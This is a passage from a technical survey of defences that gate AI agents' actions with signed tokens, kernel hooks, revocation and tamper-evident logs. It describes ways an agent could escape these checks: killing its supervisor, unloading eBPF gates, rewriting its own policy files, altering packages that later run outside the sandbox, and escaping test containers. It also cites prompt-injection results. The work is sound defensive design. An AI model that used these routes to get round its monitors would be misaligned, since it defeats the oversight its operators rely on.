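Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with four other authorisation systems for agents on 282 scripted workflows. The table gives the share of attempts that got through.

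| System | Unauthorised first action | New token for a used approval | Second use of the same token or grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% and 100% replay figures follow largely from the designs, since the other four systems keep no lasting record of each approval. The result for *Server Ledger* is more informative because Xu and colleagues built it with the same records as CapLease, but it gives the agent only a reference to the record, not the signed details. It prevented replay equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record. The signed details let a separate component inspect what the issuer approved.

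Tests of CapLease also killed and restarted the software on 12,000 schedules covering twelve failure points. CapLease never admitted an action more times than allowed, and duplicate effects occurred only when the receiving service ignored the key.

CapLease's separate rules for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. But the rules have to be correct. When the researchers deliberately labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

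The three steps took 0.92 ms on average, and eight workers together handled 4,650 operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 system calls would take about 22 seconds. CapLease is meant only for actions that a policy marks as high-risk. The same limit suits a system-call gate, since launching a deployment script may justify a ledger entry but writing a cache file does not.

A coding agent may have good reason to run the same tests twenty times while fixing one bug, and the user doesn't confirm each run. The issuer could treat the user's original request as the confirmation and allow a fixed number of test runs under it.

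### Two actions at once

A token can be unused and unexpired but no longer suit the situation. Suppose an agent has two actions under way. One uploads `report.txt` to a server, and the other writes to the same file:

| Step | Event | Policy version | State version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate approves the upload while `report.txt` holds only test results | 12 | 40 |
| 2 | The other action writes a secret key into `report.txt` | 12 | 41 |
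| 3 | The upload begins | 12 | 41 |

At step 3, the token's nonce is new and the policy has not changed. If the gate checks only those two things, it allows the upload, which sends the secret key.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and a token that prevents it. PACE checks an agent's tool calls immediately before they run, using a record of where data came from and what the user's request allows. Its token is an authentication tag over six values:

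token = Tag(q ‖ n ‖ σ ‖ ε ‖ h(L) ‖ h(M))

Here *q* identifies the attempt, *n* is a sequence number, σ is the version of the execution state and ε is the version of the policy. *L* is the stored copy of the proposed call, *M* lists the restrictions that PACE will apply to it, and *h* is a hash function. The state version changes whenever a completed action alters the recorded data or its origins. In the example, the token contains state version 40 but the current version is 41, so PACE refuses the upload.

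The second action could still write to the file after the version comparison but before the upload reads it. PACE prevents this by reserving the whole execution state, so no other checked call can begin from the moment it accepts the upload until it records the outcome. It also locks the resources that the upload uses.

Applying this to every system call would force a parallel build to run one operation at a time. A gate could instead reserve only the files an action depends on and include their hashes in the token.

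Li and colleagues prove that PACE accepts each token at most once under eight assumptions. Three are cryptographic: nobody can forge a tag, nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and each encoding has only one meaning. Three concern stored state: attempt identifiers never repeat, updates happen in a single step, and nobody can restore an older copy of the records. The last two are that PACE writes its log to disk before it sends a call and completes all its checks before anything leaves the machine.

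The assumption that token records are never replaced by older copies is easy to break by accident. If an administrator restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, the restored records may show used tokens as unused. CapLease depends on the same assumption.

The stronger claim, that PACE executes a call in the same state in which it checked the call, depends on a ninth assumption that every relevant change either passes through PACE or advances the state version. On a developer's computer, the user can edit `report.txt` in an ordinary text editor, and PACE would not detect the change. An enforcement point at an LSM hook could detect it, because the hook can cover every process on the machine.

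The proof covers a protocol that Li and colleagues specified for future use but did not include in the software they tested. That software checks for outdated state only within one process. The experiments therefore measure how well PACE decides which calls to allow. These are the results on AgentDojo, using the most successful of three attack types for each model:

| Agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | With PACE | Task score, no defence | With PACE |
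|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. The researchers also used a model to refine attacks over repeated attempts. These attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE, although with only 30 cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%. The effect on useful work varied, and on a sample of 60 AgentDyn cases the share of completed tasks fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues do not report how much delay PACE adds.

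### Ending an approval early

A user may cancel a task, or an administrator may withdraw a rule, while tokens are still valid. The enforcement point can end an approval in three ways:

| | Expiry | Revocation list | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The end time in the token | Whether the token is on a list of cancelled ones | Whether the token contains the current version number |
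| What it cancels | Each token at its own end time | Chosen tokens | Every token issued under an older version |
| Longest delay | The token's remaining lifetime | The time the updated list takes to arrive | The time the new number takes to arrive |
| If contact with the issuer fails | Still works | Misses new cancellations | Misses new versions |

Expiry is usually enough for a write token that lasts 60 seconds, but a launch token that covers an hour of testing also needs a means of revocation. The enforcement point can remove a token from the revocation list once it expires, which keeps the list short.

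If the whole machine shares a single policy version, changing it cancels many harmless tokens. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate number, an *authority epoch*, for each pair of a user and an agent. The number advances only when a change alters what that agent may do for that user. If an administrator edits a rule about databases, an agent with no database access keeps its tokens. A current epoch is not enough to authorize an action, because the particular approval may have lapsed for another reason.

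*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ties revocation to the agent's progress. For example, if an agent needs to edit `src/serialization.py` for part of a task, the paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the file when the agent requests it and withdraws the access when the relevant tests pass. In ten trials, PORTICO refused every later attempt to reuse such access, while a version without revocation allowed all ten. The trials handled requests one at a time, and Santos-Grueiro warns that with simultaneous requests, the system must check the access again immediately before the action takes effect.

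A revocation can also arrive at the same moment as the token. CapLease records the revocation and the token's reservation in one ledger, so one always comes first. The action continues if the reservation comes first and cannot begin if the revocation does. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 such races across CapLease and Server Ledger and found no violations of this rule.

### What continues after revocation

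Fatmi states that revocation must block later uses of an approval but does not undo completed ones. Actions already in progress are harder to deal with:

| What the token allowed | What happens after revocation | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a file for writing | The process can keep writing through its descriptor | Check each write, or stop every process that holds a copy |
| Mapping a file into memory for writing | The process can keep changing the file without system calls | Stop the process |
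| Starting a program | The program and its children keep running | Withdraw their grant and stop the whole control group |
| Creating a scheduled job | The job starts later, outside the agent's process tree | Delete the job, or check its authority when it runs |

Stopping the processes is the most reliable fix for the first three, because Linux has no general way for one process to close another's file descriptors. Stopping a process partway through a write can leave the file incomplete, but staged writes avoid this.

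In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a person decides before a task begins whether the agent may use each listed file, may not use it, or may read it but must then lose network access. eBPF programs at LSM hooks enforce these choices without tokens, so ContractWarden supplies only the interception half of the scheme. If an administrator removes a rule, the kernel stops applying it to new accesses, but a process that has already lost network access does not regain it. This leftover restriction is safe, whereas a leftover permission could let a process keep using access that the issuer had revoked.

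ContractWarden keeps a task's rules in force until the last process in its control group has exited. A token gate should do the same for a test run. ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests, one of which covered changing rules during a task. On file-heavy workloads, it added about 12–13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36–62% on a faster physical machine.

Scheduled jobs and work on other machines need a different approach. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a message an agent placed in a queue can still trigger an action after the agent's process has exited and its token is no longer valid. They divide revocation into a *cut*, after which the issuer grants nothing more under the old authority, and a *fence* where the effect would occur, which refuses anything that still relies on that authority.

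An action scheduled before revocation still took effect in two test runs that only cancelled the task and in one that used only a cut. It did not take effect in both runs that combined a cut with a fence, in a restart test, or in a test with an outdated process. These tests were small and used no real outside services, but they show why cancelling a token at the issuer is not enough. On a single machine, the enforcement point can act as the fence if it checks the current epoch whenever a process opens a file or launches a program. This covers the scheduled job only if the job carries the agent's session, because the system's scheduler starts the process, not the agent.

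Zhu and Wang also require a system to report "indeterminate" when it cannot prove that all the old work has stopped. A timeout does not count as success. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, adds that the audit record should include how long a revocation took to spread, which actions finished first and what exposure remains.

### Signed records of each action

The ledger that prevents replay can also show an investigator what an agent did, if nobody can quietly rewrite it. PACE's proposed log protects each entry with an authentication tag that also covers the previous entry's tag:

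zᵢ = Tag(zᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the tag on entry *i*. Changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain from that point on. However, anyone with the secret key could write a false history, and deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that looks valid.

Ganesan's design addresses both weaknesses. The Agent Authenticator is a background service, separate from the agent, that keeps the agent's login keys in secure hardware. When an agent wants to push code to a repository, for example, the authenticator checks the request against limits that a person has signed, then signs the login. At that moment it also records the agent, the person responsible, the action, the target and whether it allowed the request.

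A separate hardware key signs the records, and the authenticator replaces that key regularly so that a stolen one cannot sign records for earlier periods. Each login includes the latest hash in the chain, so every service the agent contacts holds evidence of the history up to that point, which would expose a later deletion. The authenticator also sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so an administrator who stops it leaves a visible gap.

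These records are reliable only for actions that need a login. The authenticator has to sign every such request, so it receives each one without monitoring the operating system. An edit to `settings.toml` needs no login and never passes through the authenticator. The agent's runtime can report the edit, but Ganesan labels the entry "runtime-reported" because the agent's own software produced it. If planted text or a bug caused the runtime to omit an edit, the edit would be missing from the chain, but the chain would still be intact.

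The authenticator writes its record when it signs or refuses a request, before the outcome is known, so the record cannot show whether an approved action succeeded. An enforcement point at the system call could fill this gap because it handles the edit itself. It could sign one record when it reserves the token and another when the call returns. The second record would include the token's nonce, the file's old and new hashes and the result.

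Ganesan has not yet built the full system and reports no measurements. Like CapLease and PACE, the Agent Authenticator supplies authorisation without intercepting system calls.

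## Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

A token check runs on the same machine as the agent it restrains, so a sufficiently privileged process could change the program at the hook, the record of used tokens, the supervisor or the policy files. An agent with that privilege could switch off the check and act without tokens.

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale for the strength of such protections. The scale comes from the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public project that dates from March 2026.

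| Level | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No sandbox |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation | A proxy setting that the program may ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside but an operator can reconfigure | A network proxy as the only way out |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly | Landlock, a seccomp filter |
| 4 | The absence of the protected resource from the sandbox | A small virtual machine, or a proxy that holds the passwords |

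An eBPF program on an LSM hook doesn't reach level 3 by itself. The kernel enforces its decisions, but an administrator can remove the program.

### Limits that a process cannot lift

A process can't remove its seccomp filters or Landlock rules, and its descendants inherit them. The `no_new_privs` flag is equally permanent, so `sudo` fails for the agent and everything it starts, even if the user is allowed to use it.

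The drawback is that if the user later wants to give the agent access to a second directory, a trusted launcher outside the sandbox has to start a new agent process, unless a supervisor opens the files for the agent.

Running the agent under its own user account protects the supervisor and the policy files. Linux lets a process send signals to other processes of the same user, including the signal that kills them. An agent running under the developer's account may therefore be able to kill a supervisor running under the same account, and it can edit any file the developer owns. If the agent has its own account, the kernel's ordinary permission checks block both actions.

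With separate accounts, the agent owns the files it creates, and the developer may be unable to edit them. The setup in a Fedora Magazine article on isolating coding agents avoids this by mapping user IDs so that the developer owns the files. A developer who can't create accounts can use Landlock, which in recent versions can block signals to processes outside the sandbox. Either way, the launcher has to be trustworthy, because it sets the agent's initial account and limits.

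### The program at the hook

A gate at an LSM hook works only while its eBPF program stays attached. Tux Machines' *LWN on Linux Kernel* (2026) summarises a talk in which the developer Christian Brauner described two weaknesses. The kernel removes an eBPF program once nothing refers to it, so the check can disappear if the process that loaded the program crashes. Other software can also interfere with the program by changing the data in its maps. Brauner wants Linux to prevent the removal of installed security programs and to protect their private data.

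A loader can already prevent accidental removal by *pinning* the attachment, which gives it a name in a special file system and keeps it in place after the loader exits or crashes. But root can delete that name, so pinning doesn't protect against a hostile administrator.

The agent must therefore never have root access or the administrator capabilities that control eBPF. Other software may need some of those capabilities. All Systems Go!'s *BPF Tokens in systemd* (2025), a conference abstract, describes `CAP_BPF` as an all-or-nothing privilege covering everything from simple monitoring to invasive changes to networking. A *BPF token*, which is unrelated to an action token, lets an administrator give a service only part of that privilege. A monitoring tool can then run without the privileges it would need to interfere with the gate.

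Shirudo restricts root as well. Cisco and OpenAI introduced this open-source platform in November 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026). It loads small eBPF programs that block attacks on known flaws until a permanent fix is ready, and its intended uses include sandboxing AI agents. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, in *shirudo*, explain how the design protects itself:

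1. Early in the boot process, an eBPF program attaches to LSM hooks. From then on, it checks every use of the `bpf` system call, including root's.
2. Shirudo puts a label on its own program file, its packages and its active attachments. The label is an *extended attribute*, a piece of data that the file system keeps with a file.
3. Only labelled software may access labelled objects, and other software can't add or change the label. Because the label belongs to the file, it applies whichever path or link leads there.
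4. A *TPM*, a security chip found in most modern computers, keeps a verifiable history of the protections that Shirudo has activated or removed.

Shirudo also has no permanently running background process for an attacker to stop. A token gate could protect its own hooks and maps in the same way. Shirudo's signatures cover enforcement programs, not individual actions, so it supplies interception but not tokens. Linuxiac reports one demonstration, in which Shirudo blocked an attack on a Java flaw while the affected server kept running. The demonstration supports the mitigation but didn't test whether the labels withstand an attacker with root access.

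### Signatures on eBPF programs

Sealing the gate's own program isn't enough if a privileged process can load another program that interferes with it. Alden (2025) reports in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* that Linux has been able to verify signatures on eBPF programs since version 6.18. Signing them is difficult because the loading software rewrites each program to suit the kernel it will run on, so a signature on the bytes the developer built wouldn't match the bytes the kernel receives.

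The developer signs a *loader*, a small eBPF program that is identical on every machine and prepares the real eBPF programs inside the kernel. In the version that Linux 6.18 adopted, the kernel verified the loader's signature, and the loader then checked the real programs against a hash stored in its own code.

Kernel developers disagreed about whether this was enough. James Bottomley objected that a security module had to approve the load before the loader made that comparison, so the module might record a success even if the comparison then failed. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the eBPF code, compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, whose single signature covers everything inside. Hornet, a rival security module, offered its own verification, but Torvalds (2026), in *Re: -next status as at v7.1-rc6*, refused to merge it because the eBPF developers had rejected it.

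Five weeks later, on 8 July 2026, those developers accepted a change that meets the objection, as the automated notice *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (patchwork-bot+netdevbpf, 2026) records. The kernel itself now verifies one signature over both parts:

Sig(I ‖ D)

Here I stands for the loader's instructions and D for the data that contains the real programs. The kernel verifies the same objects that the loader will use, so nobody can swap them between the check and the use. The change went into a development branch, so an administrator has to confirm that the installed kernel includes it.

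According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing*, the kernel marks each BPF program as verified or unsigned but by default still loads the unsigned ones, so a security module has to refuse them. The module also has to check which set of keys the kernel used to verify the signature, because a process that supplies its own keys can sign any program.

The documentation recommends a dedicated set of keys called the `.bpf` keyring. A boot option opens it, the startup software adds the operator's public keys, and a final command closes it. After that, nobody can add a key until the next boot. Root can still delete keys unless the startup software removes that permission. Deleting them all would prevent the kernel from loading more programs signed for that keyring, but it wouldn't remove a gate already running.

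A valid signature shows where a program came from and that nobody has altered it, but the program may still contain mistakes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Hornet* also lists a stolen signing key and attacks after loading as threats that its signatures don't protect against. Both limits also apply to the design that Linux adopted.

### Approvals and used tokens

The gate's stored state changes with every action, so it needs different protection from the gate's code. Linux can *freeze* a map, which stops programs outside the kernel from writing to it. This works for fixed data such as the issuer's public key, but not for the table of current approvals, because the trusted service has to add an entry for each token it verifies.

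Linux can also create an *exclusive* map, which only one eBPF program may use. This stops other eBPF programs from using the table, but a privileged process outside the kernel might still change it. An access rule on the `bpf` system call, like Shirudo's, can limit those changes to the trusted service. The design still relies on that service, and a bug in it could create an approval that the issuer never gave.

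The ledger on disk also needs protection from the agent, since the gate uses it to detect used tokens after a restart. The service's account should own the file, and the agent's Landlock rules should not grant access to it.

### When the supervisor stops

If the supervisor is unavailable, the gate can *fail closed* by refusing the calls it can't check, or *fail open* by letting them through. The mechanisms differ in what they do without further configuration:

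| Failure | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A seccomp supervisor exits | Calls that need its answer return an error | Closed |
| A seccomp supervisor hangs | The calling program keeps waiting | Closed, but the agent gets no error |
| The process that loaded an unpinned eBPF hook exits | The kernel removes the hook | Open |
| The issuer becomes unreachable | Existing tokens work until they expire, and nobody can get new ones | Closed for new actions |

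The supervisor needs a *watchdog*, a separate process that kills it if it stops responding. The waiting calls then fail with an error, so the agent's runtime can report the problem instead of appearing frozen.

A supervisor that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the gate fails closed, the agent can't carry out any action that needs a token during those minutes, and a build under way may stop halfway. If the gate fails open, every such action goes ahead unchecked, and an attacker who can crash or overload the supervisor can choose when that happens. Failing open is therefore hard to justify for actions important enough to need a token.

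*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) extends failing closed to the agent itself. Its "safety kernel" is a process, separate from both the agent and the operating system's kernel, that approves the agent's consequential actions. The agent won't start if it can't reach this process, and it halts consequential actions if it loses contact for longer than a set tolerance, so disabling the safety kernel also disables the agent. The tolerance keeps a brief restart of the safety kernel from ending a long task. However, an agent under an attacker's control might not halt itself, so the operating system has to enforce the stop from outside.

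Fixed rules make failing closed less disruptive. Landlock enforces them without a supervisor, so the agent can still read the project and write to its cache directories during a supervisor outage. Only calls that need a token have to wait.

Reporting can fail separately from enforcement. Shirudo builds on Tetragon, an eBPF security tool that sends its reports through an ordinary process. The summary *Sending packets directly from BPF* (LinuxBot) notes that an attacker who kills this process prevents Tetragon from reporting properly, and describes work to send the data directly from the kernel. A gate that loses its audit log should stop approving actions it can't record.

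### The signing key and the policy

Anyone who can use the issuer's private key can approve actions, so where the key is stored matters as much as how the gate verifies tokens.

| Where the key is | Who could copy it | Who could misuse it without copying it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer's process | Anyone who takes over the process, root or the kernel | The same people | Short-lived keys |
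| The kernel | Anyone who takes over the kernel | Any process with permission to request signatures or tags | Authentication tags that the kernel checks itself |
| A hardware device | Nobody, if the device works as intended | Anyone who controls software that may send it requests | The issuer's long-term key |

The signing system that Sambrook and Sovio built applies fixed checks before any request reaches the hardware device, because the device prevents theft of the signing key but not its misuse. The checks include comparing document hashes, allowing only listed tools and argument types, and limiting the number of signatures per session. The operator registers the list, and the agent can't supply or change it. If planted text takes over a session, the limit caps how many signatures the attacker can obtain.

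After a break-in at the issuer, the operator should replace even a key held in a hardware device. The intruder can't have copied the key but could have used the device to sign tokens with future dates. Hardware devices tend to sign more slowly than an ordinary processor, so a busy issuer could have the device sign a new software key every hour and use that key to sign individual tokens. A stolen software key would then work only until the hour ended.

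Separate keys also protect the record of decisions. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, the enforcement process signs each log entry with its own key, and the whole chain is signed with an operator's key that the process doesn't hold. Someone who took over the enforcement process could add false entries but couldn't rewrite earlier ones without invalidating the operator's signature.

The policy needs the same protection as the key, because an attacker who can change the policy can get the issuer to sign valid tokens for harmful actions. A coding agent has to edit files in the project directory, so the binding rules can't be stored there. If the issuer derives rules from a project's instruction files, it should use a copy that a person has approved, or the agent could rewrite its own limits for the next session. The file that starts the supervisor at boot must also be protected, since it determines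 which program runs as the supervisor.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* goes further and fixes its approval routes at compile time. It has no request that an agent could use to register a new tool or policy. This removes a class of mistakes, but adding a tool or policy then requires a new version of the program. Signed policy files are easier to update. The developers of IPE, the Linux module that restricts which programs run, originally wanted to protect data files in a similar way. According to the Linux kernel documentation, critical files were to be unreadable unless they passed an integrity check.

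### Every route to the same object

A check protects a file only if it covers every kernel interface that can change the file. Many programs try an older call when a newer one fails with "function not implemented", because old kernels return that error for calls they lack. A seccomp gate also returns it when its supervisor exits, so the older call needs the same rule.

Asynchronous interfaces such as `io_uring`, which accepts operations in batches, need particular attention. Tux Machines' *LWN on Rootkit, Cleanup on Aisle fsconfig(), Task-level io_uring Restrictions, and More* (2026) describes `io_uring` as effectively a separate system call interface whose operations seccomp can't examine. Applications that rely on seccomp therefore disable `io_uring`, which can slow down programs written to use it. In January 2026, `io_uring` maintainer Jens Axboe was developing a way to restrict individual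 operations.

An LSM hook can check requests from any interface whose code path includes the hook. A designer who combines seccomp with LSM hooks should have the seccomp filter block any system call not on its allowlist, so that calls added in later kernels stay blocked until someone reviews them. The designer can test coverage by attempting the same forbidden change to a test file through each available interface and checking that the gate refuses every attempt. These tests should be repeated after each kernel update.

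### The shared kernel and microVMs

All of these protections rely on the kernel. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions as they run, states that ordinary programs can't bypass kernel enforcement without compromising the kernel. In their work on Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the eBPF verifier and runtime, and the privileged program that loads the monitor are trustworthy.

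Seccomp, Landlock and the LSM hooks are all part of the kernel, so a flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel defeats all of them, and adding more such mechanisms doesn't help. Alex Zenla makes this argument in an interview with LinuxInsider. Her company, Edera, sells an alternative, but the argument follows from how the mechanisms work. Zenla cites a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) each escaped from test containers about half the time.

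A guard inside the kernel can make an attack harder. The Linux Kernel Runtime Guard, which reached version 1.0 in September 2025, periodically checks the kernel for signs of tampering. But an attacker who controls the kernel could in principle disable the guard, according to Tux Machines' *LWN on Kernel, Fedora and GPG 2.5, and postmarketOS* (2026).

Updating the kernel removes known flaws but is often slow. Fastabend and colleagues cite a company whose routine cycle of updates and restarts takes four weeks. When a serious kernel flaw called CopyFail appeared in 2026, blocking it across the company's machines with an eBPF program still took 26 to 30 hours. The researchers consider 24 hours too long now that language models can help attackers work faster.

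A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the microVM. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. MicroVMs start in hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine, while Sandlock needs only a few. Each microVM also needs its own memory and processor time. The magazine's example for a Python project assigns four processor cores and 4 GB of memory, half the memory of the machine on which Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock. Fedora Magazine warns that a microVM isn't a perfect boundary and recommends a full virtual machine, or one in the cloud, for software that might be dangerous.

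A microVM also affects where the token check should run. The host can check changes to a shared project directory and traffic that leaves the microVM, as Kairos does, but it can't detect each program that starts inside. A gate in the inner kernel can check program launches, but an agent that takes over that kernel can disable the gate. Like any other gate, it also needs protection from root. The runtime in Fedora Magazine's example starts every microVM as root, so the setup has to switch to an ordinary account before it launches the agent.

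A designer can put launch checks inside the microVM and the final check on file changes on the host. The signing key, the ledger and the policy belong on the host. An agent that got past the launch checks could run any program inside the microVM, but it would still need a valid token to change `settings.toml` in the real project.

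## Deciding which actions get a token

Suppose an agent requests a token to add the line `debug = true` to `settings.toml`. If the user has asked why the local tests fail, the change is sensible because detailed error messages will help find the fault. If the user has asked for a public web release, the same line could expose internal file names and database queries to visitors. The path, program, new bytes and their hash are identical in both cases. Because nothing in the system call distinguishes them, the issuer has to decide from information the kernel doesn't have, such as the user's request.

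*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, sorts that information into two records. One shows who holds authority and who passed it on, from the user through the agent to any helpers. The other shows where content came from, such as the user's message, a stored memory or a web page. An issuer needs both, because it should refuse a token if a comment in a downloaded package prompted the agent to turn on debugging, even though the user has let the agent edit the file.

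### What a kernel check cannot judge

Herman Errico, an independent researcher, argues in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* that kernel checks alone cannot make such decisions. He divides actions into four categories by how much context the decision needs. The examples here adapt his to a coding agent.

| Category | Example | What a kernel check can do alone, according to Errico |
|---|---|---|
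| Forbidden in every context | Writing to the user's SSH directory | Refuse it under a fixed rule |
| Normally allowed, but wrong in this session | Uploading a file after reading customer records | Little |
| Normally refused, but right in this session | Deleting test data at the user's request | Nothing |
| Unclear from the available context | Changing a password outside maintenance hours | Flag it, but not settle it |

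Errico bars vendors from claiming compliance with his specification based on kernel monitoring alone, because a system call contains no information about the task. A program at a kernel hook can't tell, for example, that a series of calls amounts to sending an email. He recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop behind a gateway or a check inside the agent's runtime.

The argument is too strong for the second category, because ContractWarden, described below, blocks uploads after a sensitive read entirely within the kernel once a person has listed the sensitive files. The argument does hold for anything that depends on the user's request, including the `debug = true` example.

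It is much weaker against a token scheme, in which the issuer evaluates the context and the kernel only checks the result. Tokens also fill a gap in the layered deployment that Errico describes, where the kernel layer enforces its own fixed prohibitions. A token gives that layer information that a gateway's approval of a tool call does not, namely which file writes should follow.

His specification requires five decisions, and an issuer can produce all of them. It signs a token to allow an action and withholds the token to deny it. It can also modify an action by signing a token for a safer version, wait for a person's approval, or defer the decision until it has more information. The issuer must deny a deferred action if time runs out, and any action that depends on a deferred one must also wait.

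The issuer needs context to decide whether to approve an action, and signing does not provide it. A check inside the agent's runtime has the full conversation, but it is easier to bypass than a separate gateway, which receives the user's request only if other software supplies it. An issuer should get the request directly from the user's interface at the start of the session, because an agent that relays the request could also change it. The issuer also approves a test run as a whole, so it does not judge each of the thousands of calls under that approval separately.

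AgentCap's token contains the agent's declared intent, which may be false. Suresh and Gao list gateway checks for expiry, revocation, the remaining budget, the agent's identity, the action and the resource, but not for intent. Only the policy engine that signs the token can assess whether the declared intent is believable.

Errico suggests estimating how far an agent has strayed from its task with a *semantic distance*:

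d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

Here r₀ is the user's original request and aₙ is the current action. The function *embed* turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how similar the two lists are. This could flag an agent that starts reading payroll files while fixing a test. It is less promising for `debug = true`, because a request to debug the settings and a request to prepare them for release are about much the same subject. Errico prescribes no universal threshold and reports no measurements.

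### Fixed rules

An issuer can decide using fixed rules, rules about earlier actions, or a person's approval. Each method requires different knowledge and fails in different ways.

| | Fixed rules | Rules over history | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer must know | Which files, programs and destinations are acceptable in every task | Which relevant actions have already happened, and which data are sensitive | That the right person approved this exact action |
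| Typical wrong approval | A permitted write that is harmful in this task | A harmful action after an event missing from the record | An action that the person approved without reading |
| Typical wrong refusal | An unusual action that the user wanted | A harmless download after a sensitive read | A legitimate action that nobody was available to approve |

NVIDIA recommends putting fixed rules first and keeping people for the remaining cases:

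1. The organisation forbids access to critical files outside the workspace, and no user setting or approval can override this.
2. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions cover known needs, such as reading one SSH key.
4. The system refuses everything else unless a person approves the individual case.

Only the last tier needs a token for each action. NVIDIA treats the agent's own configuration files more strictly, because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. It says users should edit those files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit.

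Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies fixed rules to scripts that agents write for operating servers. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes a runtime called Rex, whose scripts use a small language with no direct access to the operating system. Each file or network operation goes through a library that checks a policy before making the system call, so an operator can let a script read a log but not delete it. Rex suits such maintenance, but a project's existing Python tests would have to run outside Rex. Its rules are not signed tokens, and the library checks them outside the kernel.

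A fixed rule that is reasonable for most tasks can still permit harm. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that its coding agent, Codex, can by default write in the workspace, but the `.git` and `.codex` directories are read-only and network access is blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could still alter a package installed in the workspace, such as a code formatter. Git often ignores such packages, so the change might not appear among the modified files it lists. If the user's editor runs the formatter on each save, the altered code would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to make it use its permitted access as the user intends. A token scheme could allow changes to installed packages only during an approved installation.

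Rules can also be written incorrectly. GitLab says the rules for its own agent sandbox are simple to state and easy to get wrong, for instance when a forbidden domain also appears on a recommended list. Assuming that the rules are active is a more serious mistake. By default, if the sandbox can't start, a GitLab job runs without it and only logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make the job fail instead.

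### Rules over the history of actions

Like ActPlane and BPFence, Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS, enforces rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it is a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon. The macOS sandbox confines the agent, and four checkpoints handle its shell commands, Python code, calls to outside tools and network traffic. Each checkpoint consults a policy engine, which refuses any action that no rule permits.

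All four checkpoints add to one shared history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent reads a customer-data directory, whether through a shell command or a Python script. Another rule might limit the agent to three Slack posts in ten minutes. A fourth attempt in that time fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait before trying again.

An operator can use a configuration file called `box.toml` to give the agent direct access to files. The operating system limits access to those files, but reads and writes to them don't reach the policy engine, so its history omits them. If the operator grants the customer-data directory this way, the rule about web requests won't take effect, because the history won't contain the read. A rule that requires new tests after each edit would similarly miss edits in a directly granted project directory. Help Net Security advises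 leaving a file off the direct list if a rule should govern it, so that the agent has to access it through the interpreters. A monitor at kernel hooks, such as ActPlane, can record file accesses made either way.

Strands Box also relies on more trusted code than a simple sandbox, including two interpreters. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. The code still falls far short of Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. Strands Box decides which actions to allow and enforces those decisions, but Help Net Security describes no signed token for each action.

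Its rules are written in a language called Dogwood. In August, InfoQ (2026) listed several features that AWS still planned to add, including time limits tied to the clock and rules requiring an action to happen eventually, such as deleting a temporary password before the task ends. Without the first, a spending cap of $100 a day presumably covers any 24 hours rather than a calendar day.

Writing the rules takes work, which AWS has begun to automate. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Staff can see which recorded calls a change would have blocked before they accept it, then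 deploy the approved rules to Strands Box. The logic can't prove that consistent rules express what the company wants. Staff can find needless refusals by reviewing past calls, but they are unlikely to find a harmful action that no agent has tried yet.

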